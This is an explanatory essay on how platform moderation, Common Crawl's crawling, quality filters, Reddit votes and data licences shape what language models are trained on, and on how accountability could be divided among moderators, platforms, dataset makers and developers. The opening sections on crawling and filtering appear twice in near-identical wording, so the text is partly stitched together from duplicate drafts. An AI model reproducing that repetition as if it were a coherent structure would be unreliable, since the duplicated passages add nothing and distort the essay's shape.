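# Accountability for how platform decisions shape AI training data

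## How a post on a platform becomes training data

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this by training on an enormous collection of writing, a good share of which comes from websites where the public can post, such as forums, social networks and encyclopedias that anyone can edit. The organisations that run these sites are usually called platforms. Their staff, volunteers and software remove some posts, leave others up, label or rank posts, and restrict who can see them. All of this is moderation in the broad sense, and platforms do it to keep their sites lawful, usable and profitable.

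A platform's decisions about what to allow and remove also affect what text a developer, the company or research group that trains a model, can copy. Hardly anyone on a platform considers this when making those decisions. So it is unclear who should be accountable when a model repeats a rumour that a forum didn't remove, or provides little information on a subject that a forum didn't allow. Some laws govern how platforms treat their users, and some newer ones govern what developers must disclose. The text usually passes through other organisations, most of them unknown to the public, before it reaches the developer.

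### From the forum to the crawl

A woman might post on a health forum that her antidepressant has ruined her sex life, and add what her doctor suggested. She chooses the words and probably pictures other forum members reading them, but she has no practical way to find out whether they will be used to train a model.

A moderator then decides whether the post may stay. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) describes moderation as a system for administering speech in bulk, under rules that vary between platforms and communities. Some health forums, for example, forbid members to pass on medical advice, while others exist for that purpose. The moderator, who may be a volunteer, judges from the post, the local rule and perhaps the author's record, none of which has anything to do with AI. Removal takes the post off the page, and downvotes move it to where fewer people will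 read it or link to it.

A surviving post can leave the forum in two ways. The platform may sell developers access to its text under a licence, in which case it at least knows the buyer. Or a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them, may copy the page for free. A crawl is the collection of copies made at a given time. The best-known crawls come from Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit that gives them away. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, captured between 7 and 20 August. Some of the largest companies run their own crawlers, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) still describes Common Crawl as central to most AI training.

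For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) asked Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer how it chooses which pages to collect. The crawler ranks web domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a domain is to all the others through links. A domain one link away adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and so on. A higher score makes the crawler more likely to visit a domain and increases the number of pages it fetches there. Even from Wikipedia, it collects only a sample of pages. Whether it collects the woman's post therefore depends a good deal on how well connected her forum is, and hardly at all on the post's quality.

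The crawls are monthly snapshots, so they will probably miss a post that a moderator deletes within an hour. If the post is still up when the crawler visits, a copy stays in that month's archive even after the forum removes the original. A site can also block the crawler entirely, as Facebook was doing long before the current disputes over AI.

Common Crawl does very little moderating, apart from keeping its crawler out of networks of spam pages. Its director told Baack that it was "sort of up to the downstream user to do content classification", partly because researchers measuring hate speech need it to be in the data. That is a reasonable position for an archive, but it means that the first organisation to handle the post outside the forum leaves the next one to judge its quality.

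### The second round of selection

A raw crawl is full of menus, error messages, duplicate pages, pornography and abuse, so developers normally train on a filtered version. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran several standard filters on a sample of Common Crawl and counted the tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) that remained. Keeping only English text left 28.2% of the sample. A widely copied recipe called RefinedWeb left 13%, and the stricter DCLM-Baseline left 2.1%.

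*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, illustrates the steps. The team took Common Crawl data up to October 2025, blocked known malicious web addresses, kept documents in English and Chinese, and ran a classifier for sensitive content. It then used two further models to remove unwanted lines and discard documents that did not score as high quality.

Developers often train models on data that someone else filtered. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) used three ready-made datasets derived from Common Crawl and kept the filters their makers had applied. Removing duplicates across its sources cut 11.6% of the tokens, mostly because those three datasets overlapped. Developers who reuse datasets this way inherit the makers' filtering standards, and the makers may never hear of the models those standards affect.

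The woman's post could easily be removed at this stage. Baack notes that C4, a popular filtered version of Common Crawl, dropped every page containing a word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities. Such a rule ignores context, so it can delete her post because she named a body part or because somebody further down the thread swore.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters of this general kind on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This suggests that filters discard a lot of text that an ordinary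 reader would not object to. I would not read 88.5% as an error rate for the web, though, because there were only two annotators and the sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the filters disagreed.

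## How a post on a platform becomes training data

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, much of it from websites where the public can post, such as forums, social networks and encyclopedias that anyone can edit. The organisations that run these sites, usually called platforms, moderate posts using staff, volunteers and software. Moderation, in the broad sense, includes removing a post, labelling it, ranking it, restricting who can see it, or leaving it up. Platforms do this to keep their sites lawful, usable and profitable.

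Platforms' decisions about which posts to allow also affect what text is available to developers, the companies and research groups that train models. Few people on a platform consider this when making those decisions. So when a model repeats a rumour that a forum did not remove, or gives little information about a subject that a forum did not allow, it is unclear who should be held accountable. Some laws govern how platforms treat their users, and some newer ones govern what developers must disclose. Text usually passes through other organisations, most of them unknown to the public, before it reaches a developer.

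### From the forum to the crawl

A woman might write on a health forum that her antidepressant has ruined her sex life, and add what her doctor suggested. She chooses the words and probably pictures other members reading them, but she has no practical way of finding out whether they will end up in a model.

A moderator then decides whether the post may stay. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) describes moderation at this scale as a system for administering speech in bulk, under rules that vary between platforms and communities. Some health forums, for example, forbid members from passing on medical advice, while others exist for that purpose. The moderator, who may be a volunteer, considers the post, the local rule and perhaps the author's record, none of which has anything to do with AI. Removal takes the post off the page, while downvotes move it down to where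 fewer people will read or link to it.

A surviving post can leave the forum in two ways. The platform may sell developers licensed access to its text, in which case it at least knows the buyer. Or a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them, may copy the page without payment. The resulting collection of copies, taken at a given time, is called a crawl. The best-known crawls come from Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit that gives them away. Its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, captured between 7 and 20 August, according to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Some of the largest companies run their own crawlers, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) still describes Common Crawl as central to most AI training.

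Common Crawl's crawler ranks web domains by harmonic centrality, according to Baack (2024), who interviewed the organization's director and main crawl engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. Harmonic centrality adds up how close a domain is to all the others through links. A domain one link away contributes 1 to the score, a domain two links away contributes 1/2, and so on. A higher score makes the crawler more likely to visit a domain and increases the number of pages it fetches there. Even from Wikipedia, it takes only a sample. The chance that it collects the woman's post therefore depends a good deal on how well connected her forum is, and hardly at all on the quality of the post.

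The monthly crawls are snapshots with gaps between them, so a post that a moderator deletes within an hour will probably leave no copy, while one that is still up when the crawler visits can remain in that month's archive after the forum removes it. A site can also block the crawler entirely, as Facebook was doing long before the current disputes over AI.

Common Crawl moderates very little, apart from keeping its crawler out of networks of spam pages. Its director told Baack that it was "sort of up to the downstream user to do content classification", partly because researchers measuring hate speech need it to be in the data. This is reasonable for an archive, but it means that the first organisation to handle the post outside the forum leaves judging its quality to whoever uses the data next.

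### The second round of selection

A raw crawl is full of menus, error messages, duplicate pages, pornography and abuse, so it is normally filtered before developers train on it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran several standard filters on a sample of Common Crawl and measured what remained in tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). Keeping only English text left 28.2% of the sample. A recipe modelled on a dataset called RefinedWeb left 13%, and the stricter DCLM-Baseline left 2.1%.

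*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, shows roughly what the steps are. The team took Common Crawl data up to October 2025, blocked known malicious web addresses, kept documents in English and Chinese, and ran a classifier for sensitive content. It then used other models to remove unwanted lines and discard documents that did not score as high quality.

Developers often train models on data that someone else has filtered. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) used three ready-made datasets, all derived from Common Crawl, and kept the filters that their makers had applied. Dataset makers' judgments about what to filter out can therefore shape models that the makers may never hear of.

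The woman's post could easily be filtered out at this stage. Baack notes that C4, a popular filtered version of Common Crawl, dropped pages containing words from a crowdsourced list of obscenities. A rule like that applies regardless of context, so it can exclude her post because she named a body part or because somebody further down the thread swore.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This is not an error rate for the whole web, because there were only two annotators and the sample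 deliberately favoured sentences on which the filters disagreed. It does suggest that filters remove a lot of text that an ordinary reader would not object to. One of the four filters, HateBERT, was trained on posts from communities that Reddit banned for abuse, so a platform's moderation decisions can influence, years later, what a developer filters out of other people's writing.

### From the corpus to the answer

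Developers combine the text that remains after filtering with books, scientific papers, computer code and licensed text to form the corpus, the collection on which the model trains. Few developers publish a full description of their corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025) provides one, for a main corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, works through this corpus one passage at a time. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce that error. The procedure does not record which page caused which adjustment. A post of 200 tokens would make up about one part in thirty billion of the Olmo 3 corpus, so removing one post will almost never matter,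 but removing every post of a certain kind might matter if the site supplies much of the public writing on its subject.

The Olmo 3 team then continued training on a smaller mix of 100 billion tokens, which combined its best text with practice problems, and afterward trained the model to follow instructions. A company that builds a chatbot on a finished model usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user does not see. Several companies may each add one, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each can see only its own. When someone asks the chatbot about antidepressants and sex, all these choices affect the answer, and neither that person nor the company running the chatbot can readily tell which choice had which effect.

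### How far platforms govern the data

Data governance ordinarily means deciding what data an organisation keeps, in what form, and who may use it. Platforms make these decisions for a large part of the world's public writing. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) describes preparing a corpus as making "judgments about which text is worth learning from". Moderators make a different judgment, about what belongs on a particular site, but their removals also limit the text a model can learn from. Filtering a corpus can only remove text, so a developer cannot restore a post that a platform took down before anyone copied it, and will usually not know that anything is missing.

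Platforms only partly determine what models learn. Developers choose their sources, decide how heavily to weight each one, and may discard 98% of a crawl. If a forum's rules have excluded some information, a developer that notices the gap can look for it elsewhere or pay someone to write it.

If developers came to filter less, platforms' decisions would account for more of the selection that remains. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a small sample of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it. Given long enough training, models with about 330 million or more parameters (adjustable numbers) predicted text better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. But the researchers estimated that training on the full archive might become better than training on filtered versions only at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, and the open models that the Olmo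 3 team used for comparison had taken at most about 10^25. The study also mainly measured how well models predict text, so its results don't give developers a reason to drop filters they use for safety.

### Three things that accountability can mean

People who call for accountability may want an explanation, payment or correction. An explanation requires somebody to say what they decided and why. *Computer Says No* (2021) draws on a definition of this sort, in which several actors have an "obligation to explain and justify" what they did. Payment can be compensation to an injured person or a fine. Correction requires someone with the power to change what went wrong.

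Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, treat the three as parts of one mechanism, in which an organisation gives an account of itself to a body such as a regulator, which may then impose a penalty or require a change in design. Between the forum and the chatbot, one part can easily happen without the others. The forum might owe the woman an explanation for deleting her post but owe nothing to people who later get poor answers from a model. If it admits the mistake and restores the post, no existing model changes, because the post must first go through another crawl, filter and training run. A developer might pay damages for a bad answer without knowing which text to add.

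### The problem of many hands

The problem of many hands is older than AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, arguing that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought that blaming whoever sits at the top, or the organisation as a whole, distorted what responsibility means. *Accountability in a computerized society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) applied the idea to software and listed it first among four barriers to accountability, alongside the treatment of bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without liability for it.

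Both were thinking largely of people inside organisations, or of software built from a few components. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the people who contribute to an AI system are now spread across separate organisations joined by flows of data, and that typically nobody controls the whole. Each organisation has an "accountability horizon": it can identify those it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step further on, but nobody beyond that. Their main case is a business that buys AI as a service from a cloud company, where there is at least a contract. A forum and a developer connected only by a free crawl have no contract, so the horizon is closer still. The forum may find the crawler's visit in its server logs, but it cannot trace the copy from there into a particular model.

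In *Dislocated accountabilities in the “AI supply chain”*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who build systems from modules made by others. Many did not think it was their job to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that companies tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when several companies' work is combined.

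*No One to Blame* (2026) lists gaps between organisations and untraceable chains of cause among the conditions under which accountability for AI cannot be achieved. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, is less pessimistic, and his argument transfers well to AI. Even if no one can say who caused an oil spill, it may be possible to name who skipped the usual safety checks on the well. Similarly, no single party is responsible for a model's bad advice about antidepressants, but we can still identify the dataset maker who removed health pages by filtering for rude words and the developer who used the resulting dataset without checking it.

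### Control, knowledge and benefit

Once a complaint is specific, three tests help to assign responsibility: control, knowledge and benefit. The first two cover most of Thompson's criteria, which are that a person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and that the person acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes similar criteria for companies, dividing responsibility by "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". The benefit test responds to a criticism by Cobbe and colleagues that rules aimed at the last company in line can shield the producers who make the money. Making a profit doesn't prove that someone was at fault, but it is a reason to ask them to bear some of the cost.

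| Who | Control over what models learn | Knowledge | Benefit from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Single posts; sometimes a community's rules | The post and its setting | Usually none |
| Platform | Site-wide rules, crawler access, licences | What it removed and who holds a licence | Fees, if it sells its text |
| Crawl operator | Which sites and how many pages | Which pages it copied; little about later use | For Common Crawl, more users, money and staff |
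| Dataset maker | Filters that others reuse | What its filters discard | Reputation, or a better model of its own |
| Developer | Sources, weights, filters, later training | Its corpus and its model, but not what platforms removed | Income from the model |

The developer has more control than the platform and, in most cases, benefits more. Knowledge is split between them. The developer can test the model but cannot see what the platform took down, and the platform has that record but cannot see the model. Thompson found the same pattern in government, where the people who knew of a defect often lacked the power to fix it, and those with the power often did not know about it.

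But he did not accept ignorance as a complete excuse. Some faults are common enough that a competent official should expect them without foreseeing the particular case. By that standard, a volunteer who deletes a post about antidepressants has a good defence. A platform that sells its archive to AI companies has a weaker one because it knows why the buyers want the text, even if it could not have predicted any particular answer. A developer that reuses someone else's filter can run it on a sample and read what it removes.

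## Removals, votes and community rules as data selection

A developer cannot check a platform's removals by reading a sample, because the removed posts are usually gone. Most of the evidence about removals comes from Reddit, a site divided into forums called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. In two subreddits about university admissions, *Secondhand Stress* (2026) found deletion or removal marks on 81,835 of 1,587,512 archived posts and comments, or 5.15%. That count includes posts and comments from people who deleted them or closed their accounts, so moderators are responsible for only part of it.

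### Removal and the date of the crawl

Researchers can study Reddit's removals because a project called Pushshift copied the site for years. By April 2019 it held about 652 million submissions (the posts that start a thread) and 5.6 billion comments, according to *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020). Whether a removed comment's text survives depends on whether Pushshift copied it before the removal. Many removed comments remain only as placeholders, which *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022) discarded from its data on a forum about quitting work. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) compared counts of such placeholders with moderators' logs for 129 subreddits and found a correlation of about 0.80. The archive is therefore a fair record of how much moderators removed in each subreddit, but not of what the removed comments said.

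A removal after the crawl can still affect a corpus, depending on how the developer handles duplicates. The *Olmo 3* team drew on 104 Common Crawl releases up to the end of 2024, in which the same page can appear many times. Among nearly identical copies, the team kept the one with the latest crawl date. If a moderator deletes one comment from a long thread between two crawls, and the two copies of the thread are similar enough, the later copy replaces the earlier one and the comment drops out of the corpus. Taking down the whole page may have less effect, because there is no later copy to replace the old one, which can stay in the corpus.

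Banning a whole community also removes its acceptable posts. In June 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits under new rules against inciting violence and promoting hate. Pushshift had already copied them, so *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021) could still collect six months of posts from 15 of the banned forums. Developers could also collect such posts, but *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, excluded everything from 26,123 subreddits that Reddit had banned or that carried a lot of sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" material. A ban in 2020 could therefore keep a harmless post from 2012 out of the corpus.

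When a platform reviews contributions before publishing them, crawlers can't collect the ones it rejects. Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, reviews edits this way, so even an archive that copied the site every minute would miss the rejected edits.

When a platform reverses a removal on appeal, later crawls can pick up the post. A corpus built from a single crawl taken while the post was down will lack it, while one built from a hundred crawls has many more chances to include it. But a post restored after most readers have moved on will probably collect few votes and links, which developers use to choose text.

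### Labels, age gates and votes

Labelling a post leaves it on the site, but a developer can treat the label as a reason to drop it from training data. For its Reddit portion, *Dolma* started with 378 million posts and comments from Pushshift and discarded anything that users had deleted or marked "over 18", or that moderators had removed. The woman who wrote about her antidepressant and her sex life might well mark her post "over 18" out of courtesy. It would then be missing from the corpus, even though nobody on the forum would have objected to it. On other sites, an age gate that requires visitors to log in can stop a crawler before it reaches the text.

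The team also dropped comments shorter than 500 characters and comments with a net score (upvotes minus downvotes) below three. It justified the vote rule by saying that low scores are more common deep in a thread and on material likely to start heated arguments. Neither reason has much to do with whether a comment is true. The threshold is also inexact because Reddit blurs the scores it publishes to hinder spam bots, so chance can determine whether a comment near the threshold is kept.

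Pushshift sometimes still had the text of posts that Reddit's moderators or voters had rejected, but the Dolma team chose to follow those judgments. A platform can fairly say that it never asked anyone to do that.

### From WebText to the first quality classifiers

Reddit votes helped determine which web pages GPT-2 was trained on. OpenAI wanted a large body of readable web text for the model, but Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that much of Common Crawl was unintelligible and that sorting it by hand would cost too much. They instead collected the web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, Reddit's name for its vote score. They took the score as a rough sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". This gave them 45 million links and, after cleaning, about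 8 million documents, which they called WebText. *WebText Background*, written for the open replication OpenWebText2, describes Reddit as offering "decentralized curation by design".

Reddit's users were curating for each other, and they were an unusual group. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) cite a 2016 survey in which 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were under 30. They also found that 1% of the web domains in an open copy of WebText supplied 75% of the documents, with British and American news sites at the top.

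For GPT-3, OpenAI extended this selection to pages that no Reddit user had voted on. It trained a classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories, to distinguish text that OpenAI considered good, including WebText, Wikipedia and books, from a random sample of Common Crawl. The classifier then scored new pages by how closely their word patterns resembled those of the good text.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was small. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, and so was a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. Together, the school and neighbourhood measures explained only about 14% of the variation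 between schools.

An article's topic mattered much more. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, while using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. Most damagingly, the researchers found no significant difference between the scores of articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. The classifier was measuring resemblance to certain kinds of published writing, and a first-person account of a drug's side effects doesn't resemble them much. The researchers warn that their findings may not carry over to social media, so the school figures can't be used to estimate how low such an account would score.

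### How open corpora select text now

Recent open corpora still depend on Reddit votes, though less directly. The strict DCLM filter that Mohri and colleagues tested uses a classifier trained on good and bad examples. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the good examples are a set of AI-generated instructions with answers and the top-voted answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. The bad examples are random web pages. The web text for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, was the 10% of pages that this classifier scored highest, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

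*Olmo 3* kept the ExplainLikeImFive answers and added two collections of chatbot conversations to the good examples. It then divided web pages into 24 topics, split each topic into 20 quality bands, and used the bands to decide how often each page appears in training. In the paper's example schedule, the lowest 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. A page that reads like a popular explanation can therefore be repeated several times.

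What these filters treat as "quality" depends heavily on the examples they are trained on. The GPT-3 classifier gave professional news higher scores than school newspapers. The DCLM classifier, by contrast, may have learned to treat news articles as low quality because they are not written as questions and answers, according to *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), which examined pages with extreme scores.

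Other developers have replaced voters with a language model. For *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French models, the team used Meta's Llama 3.1 to grade a sample of documents, trained a smaller classifier to imitate the grades, and selected the top 10% of the corpus. *From Data to Device* (2026) used a similar method on German text and classed 53% of it as non-educational. Some evidence suggests that newer methods work better than Reddit-based ones. In a comparison in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), models trained on data selected with the ExplainLikeImFive classifier averaged 51.4% on a set of tests, while those trained on data selected with a rival, BETR, averaged 53.8%.

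When a language model judges which pages to keep, the selection still reflects the habits of particular websites. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier, rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. Across three classifiers, between 5% and just over 7% of pages moved from rejection to acceptance. A page on an unrelated site therefore has a better chance of selection if it follows the style rules that Wikipedia's editors wrote for an encyclopedia.

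### Lists of favoured communities

Developers also choose communities by name. To train preference models, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used pairs of Reddit comment threads that differed only in the last comment, labelling the one with more upvotes as better (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). Preference models predict which of two texts people would prefer, and can then guide a chatbot's training. The researchers accepted threads only from a "whitelist" of subreddits that they believed had the best data. The whitelist names 50, from r/AskHistorians to r/Showerthoughts, and includes r/UpliftingNews twice. They left out r/AmItheAsshole, where users judge each other's conduct, because it overlapped with one of their later datasets.

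The same team also built training data from Wikipedia editors' reversals of suspected vandalism. The researchers took each affected section before and after the reversal and labelled the repaired version as better, which produced 1.4 million training pairs. An ordinary copy of Wikipedia would leave out the vandalism, but these pairs include it as an example of what to avoid.

Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, accusing it of copying users' comments without permission. The complaint cites the 2021 paper, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI*. According to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*, the complaint presents the paper's list of subreddits as naming high-quality sources for training Claude, the company's chatbot. Anthropic disputes Reddit's claims. The list shows which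 communities Anthropic's researchers valued in 2021, but not what any later model was trained on. The researchers used 1.1 million pairs from those subreddits in experiments with preference models, while the pretraining data in the same paper was mostly filtered Common Crawl and books.

In 2025 the *Olmo 3* team picked subreddits it considered academically relevant and used an OpenAI model to turn their posts and replies into multiple-choice questions. These questions made up 5.9 billion tokens of the smaller mix used after pretraining, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied only 2.5 billion tokens to the main corpus. A volunteer who moderates one of the chosen subreddits probably has far more influence on the model than one who moderates an ordinary forum, and may not know it.

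### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how a platform's decisions and a developer's filter combine. Suppose users write 1,000,000 posts, and 20,000 of them break the rules. A strict platform removes 90% of the rule-breaking posts before the crawl, and a lenient one removes 50%. The developer then applies a filter that catches 80% of the rule-breaking posts that remain.

| Rule-breaking posts | Strict platform | Lenient platform |
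|---|---|---|
| Written by users | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Left at the time of the crawl | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Left after the developer's filter | 400 | 2,000 |

After filtering, the lenient platform's text still contains five times as many rule-breaking posts as the strict platform's. If *B* posts break the rules, the platform removes a share *r* and the filter catches a share *f* of the rest, then *B*(1 − *r*)(1 − *f*) remain. Dividing the lenient platform's result by the strict one's cancels both *B* and (1 − *f*), leaving 0.5/0.1 = 5. The filter does reduce the difference from 8,000 posts to 1,600. But the lenient platform's filtered text contains 2,000 rule-breaking posts, as many as the strict platform's unfiltered text. To match the 400 left in the strict platform's filtered text, the developer would need a filter that catches 96% of the rule-breaking posts that the lenient platform leaves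 up.

The calculation assumes that the filter works equally well on both sets of posts, which is doubtful. Strict moderators will have removed the most blatant cases, which are also the easiest for software to catch. If the filter caught only 60% of the strict platform's remaining posts, 800 would survive and the gap would shrink to a factor of two and a half.

A developer can narrow the gap by filtering a lenient platform's text more harshly, but it may choose a milder filter to keep more text. *Dolma* tested two settings for its filters against toxic content. The harsher one removed roughly 30 to 35% of the text and generally produced better models, while the milder one removed 5.5 to 7.3%. *Dolma* used the milder setting because the harsher one would have left it short of its target amount of text.

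Moderators also remove acceptable posts by mistake. If the strict platform wrongly removes 2% of the 980,000 acceptable posts, it loses 19,600, more than the 18,000 posts it was right to remove. No filter setting can restore the wrongly removed posts.

### What a developer cannot get back

A developer can therefore filter out posts that a platform should have removed, and shares responsibility for those that get through, but usually cannot recover posts that the platform removed by mistake. Those missing posts are also unlikely to be a random sample. If moderators err mostly on posts about sex or drugs, an overall error rate of 2% could mean losing a very large share of what people wrote on those subjects.

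Archives are the main exception. Researchers in 2026 still work with old copies of Reddit. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) got its posts and their vote scores from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for research data, and *Students' Perceptions of Peer Grading* (2026) used an archive that runs from 2005 to 2025. Wikipedia publishes the full edit history of its pages, so Anthropic's researchers could read vandalism that editors had already undone. But Pushshift's Reddit archive may have missed comments that disappeared soon after posting, and automated moderation often removes comments within seconds. Reddit and Wikipedia are also unusually well documented, while a small health forum is unlikely to have anyone archiving it.

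Other websites may hold the same information. A drug's common side effects appear in leaflets, journals and many other forums, so losing one forum's posts about them would change little. But the amount of duplication on the web overstates this protection. *Olmo 3* reports discarding 67% of its filtered web documents as exact copies, but these included repeated crawls of the same page, which don't help if the post was never there to crawl. The loss is greatest where one community produced most of the public writing on a subject, as can happen with a rare illness or a small language.

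Developers can also generate text to fill a gap. This works well when the facts exist somewhere and only the form is wrong, as when the Olmo 3 team turned Reddit threads into exam questions. A model asked to write a thousand posts about antidepressants would draw on what it had already learned, mostly from text that had survived moderation. If patients had described an unusual side effect only in posts that moderators deleted, the model could not supply it, and the developer would have to ask patients again.

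## Crawler blocks, data licences and deletion notices

A developer may be unable to collect a post even if moderators leave it up, because the platform also decides who may copy it. A platform can ask crawlers to stay away, block them, or sell access under a contract. The contract can require the buyer to delete posts that are later removed from the platform, whereas a company that crawls the site isn't notified when a post is removed.

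### How a site keeps crawlers out

The oldest method is robots.txt, a text file in which a site lists the pages that each crawler may visit. Compliance is voluntary. The Internet Engineering Task Force's technical standard for these files, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022), states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". In December 2025 an American judge, Sidney Stein, similarly ruled in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI that crawling a site against its robots.txt file does not break the ban on circumventing access controls in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). According to Sookman (2025), this was the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation.

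Terms of use are meant to bind visitors as a contract. Reddit's terms forbid scraping, the automated copying of pages, without its written consent. But a crawler doesn't click "I agree", so its developer can dispute having accepted the terms.

Other methods block or slow crawlers. A login wall shows pages only to people with accounts, and a rate limit caps how many pages one internet address can request in a given time. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) against several scraping companies lists rate limits among the site's defences, along with captchas (puzzles meant to be hard for software) and tools for detecting unusual traffic.

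Some sites leave the blocking to Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors and can block a crawler before it reaches the site. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and started testing a system that lets sites charge for each page crawled. The default block can therefore keep a small forum out of a corpus even if the forum's owner never thought about it.

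Site owners tolerated search engines' crawlers partly because search engines sent them readers. AI companies send far fewer. In July 2025, Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, fetched 38,000 pages for every visit that Anthropic referred back, down from 286,930 in January, according to Cloudflare figures reported by the trade site PPC Land.

### How much of the web is closed

The usual baseline is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of 14,000 web domains used in AI training sets. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, found that in the year to spring 2024, robots.txt files came to restrict about 5% of all tokens in C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was at least 28%. Terms of use restricted 45% of C4. Many sites forbade in their terms what their robots.txt files still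 allowed, and crawlers normally read only robots.txt.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) counted sites instead of tokens, so its figures don't continue that series. About a quarter of the thousand most visited websites restricted AI crawlers, compared with a tenth of the top million. Among news outlets, 34.2% blocked OpenAI's crawler, as did 55% of those with a record of accurate reporting. If developers respected every block and bought no licences, their new data would contain a smaller share of reliable journalism.

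Blocking crawlers doesn't remove copies they have already made. *Olmo 3* used crawls up to the end of 2024, so a site that blocked crawlers in summer 2024 could still have years of older pages in the corpus. Blocks mainly affect recent text, which is also what platforms can charge most for.

### What a Reddit licence covers

Reddit users own what they write and grant Reddit a licence to it. Reddit supplies this text in bulk through its Data API, which lets other programs request data. Users of the API need Reddit's authorisation and must accept limits on what they do with the data and how long they keep it. Training a model requires a separate agreement, which both Google and OpenAI have. Google announced its agreement in February 2024, and The IPKat's *Fakery, free-riding and the fight for SERP data* put the price at $60 million a year.

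Reddit's Public Content Policy, published in May 2024, bars these buyers from using deleted posts or making the content available to law enforcement agencies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). PPC Land reports that it also bars some categories of content, such as sexually explicit material. The woman's post about her antidepressant and her sex life might fall under that ban, depending on how Reddit applies it.

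### Following a deletion notice

Reddit requires its AI licensees to connect to its Compliance API, which notifies them when a user deletes something. Socialgist, a company that resells Reddit data, documents an earlier feed of the same kind in its *Reddit Compliance Integration Guide*. Socialgist's customers have been required to use that feed since April 2019. It may differ in detail from the Compliance API, but it shows how such notices work.

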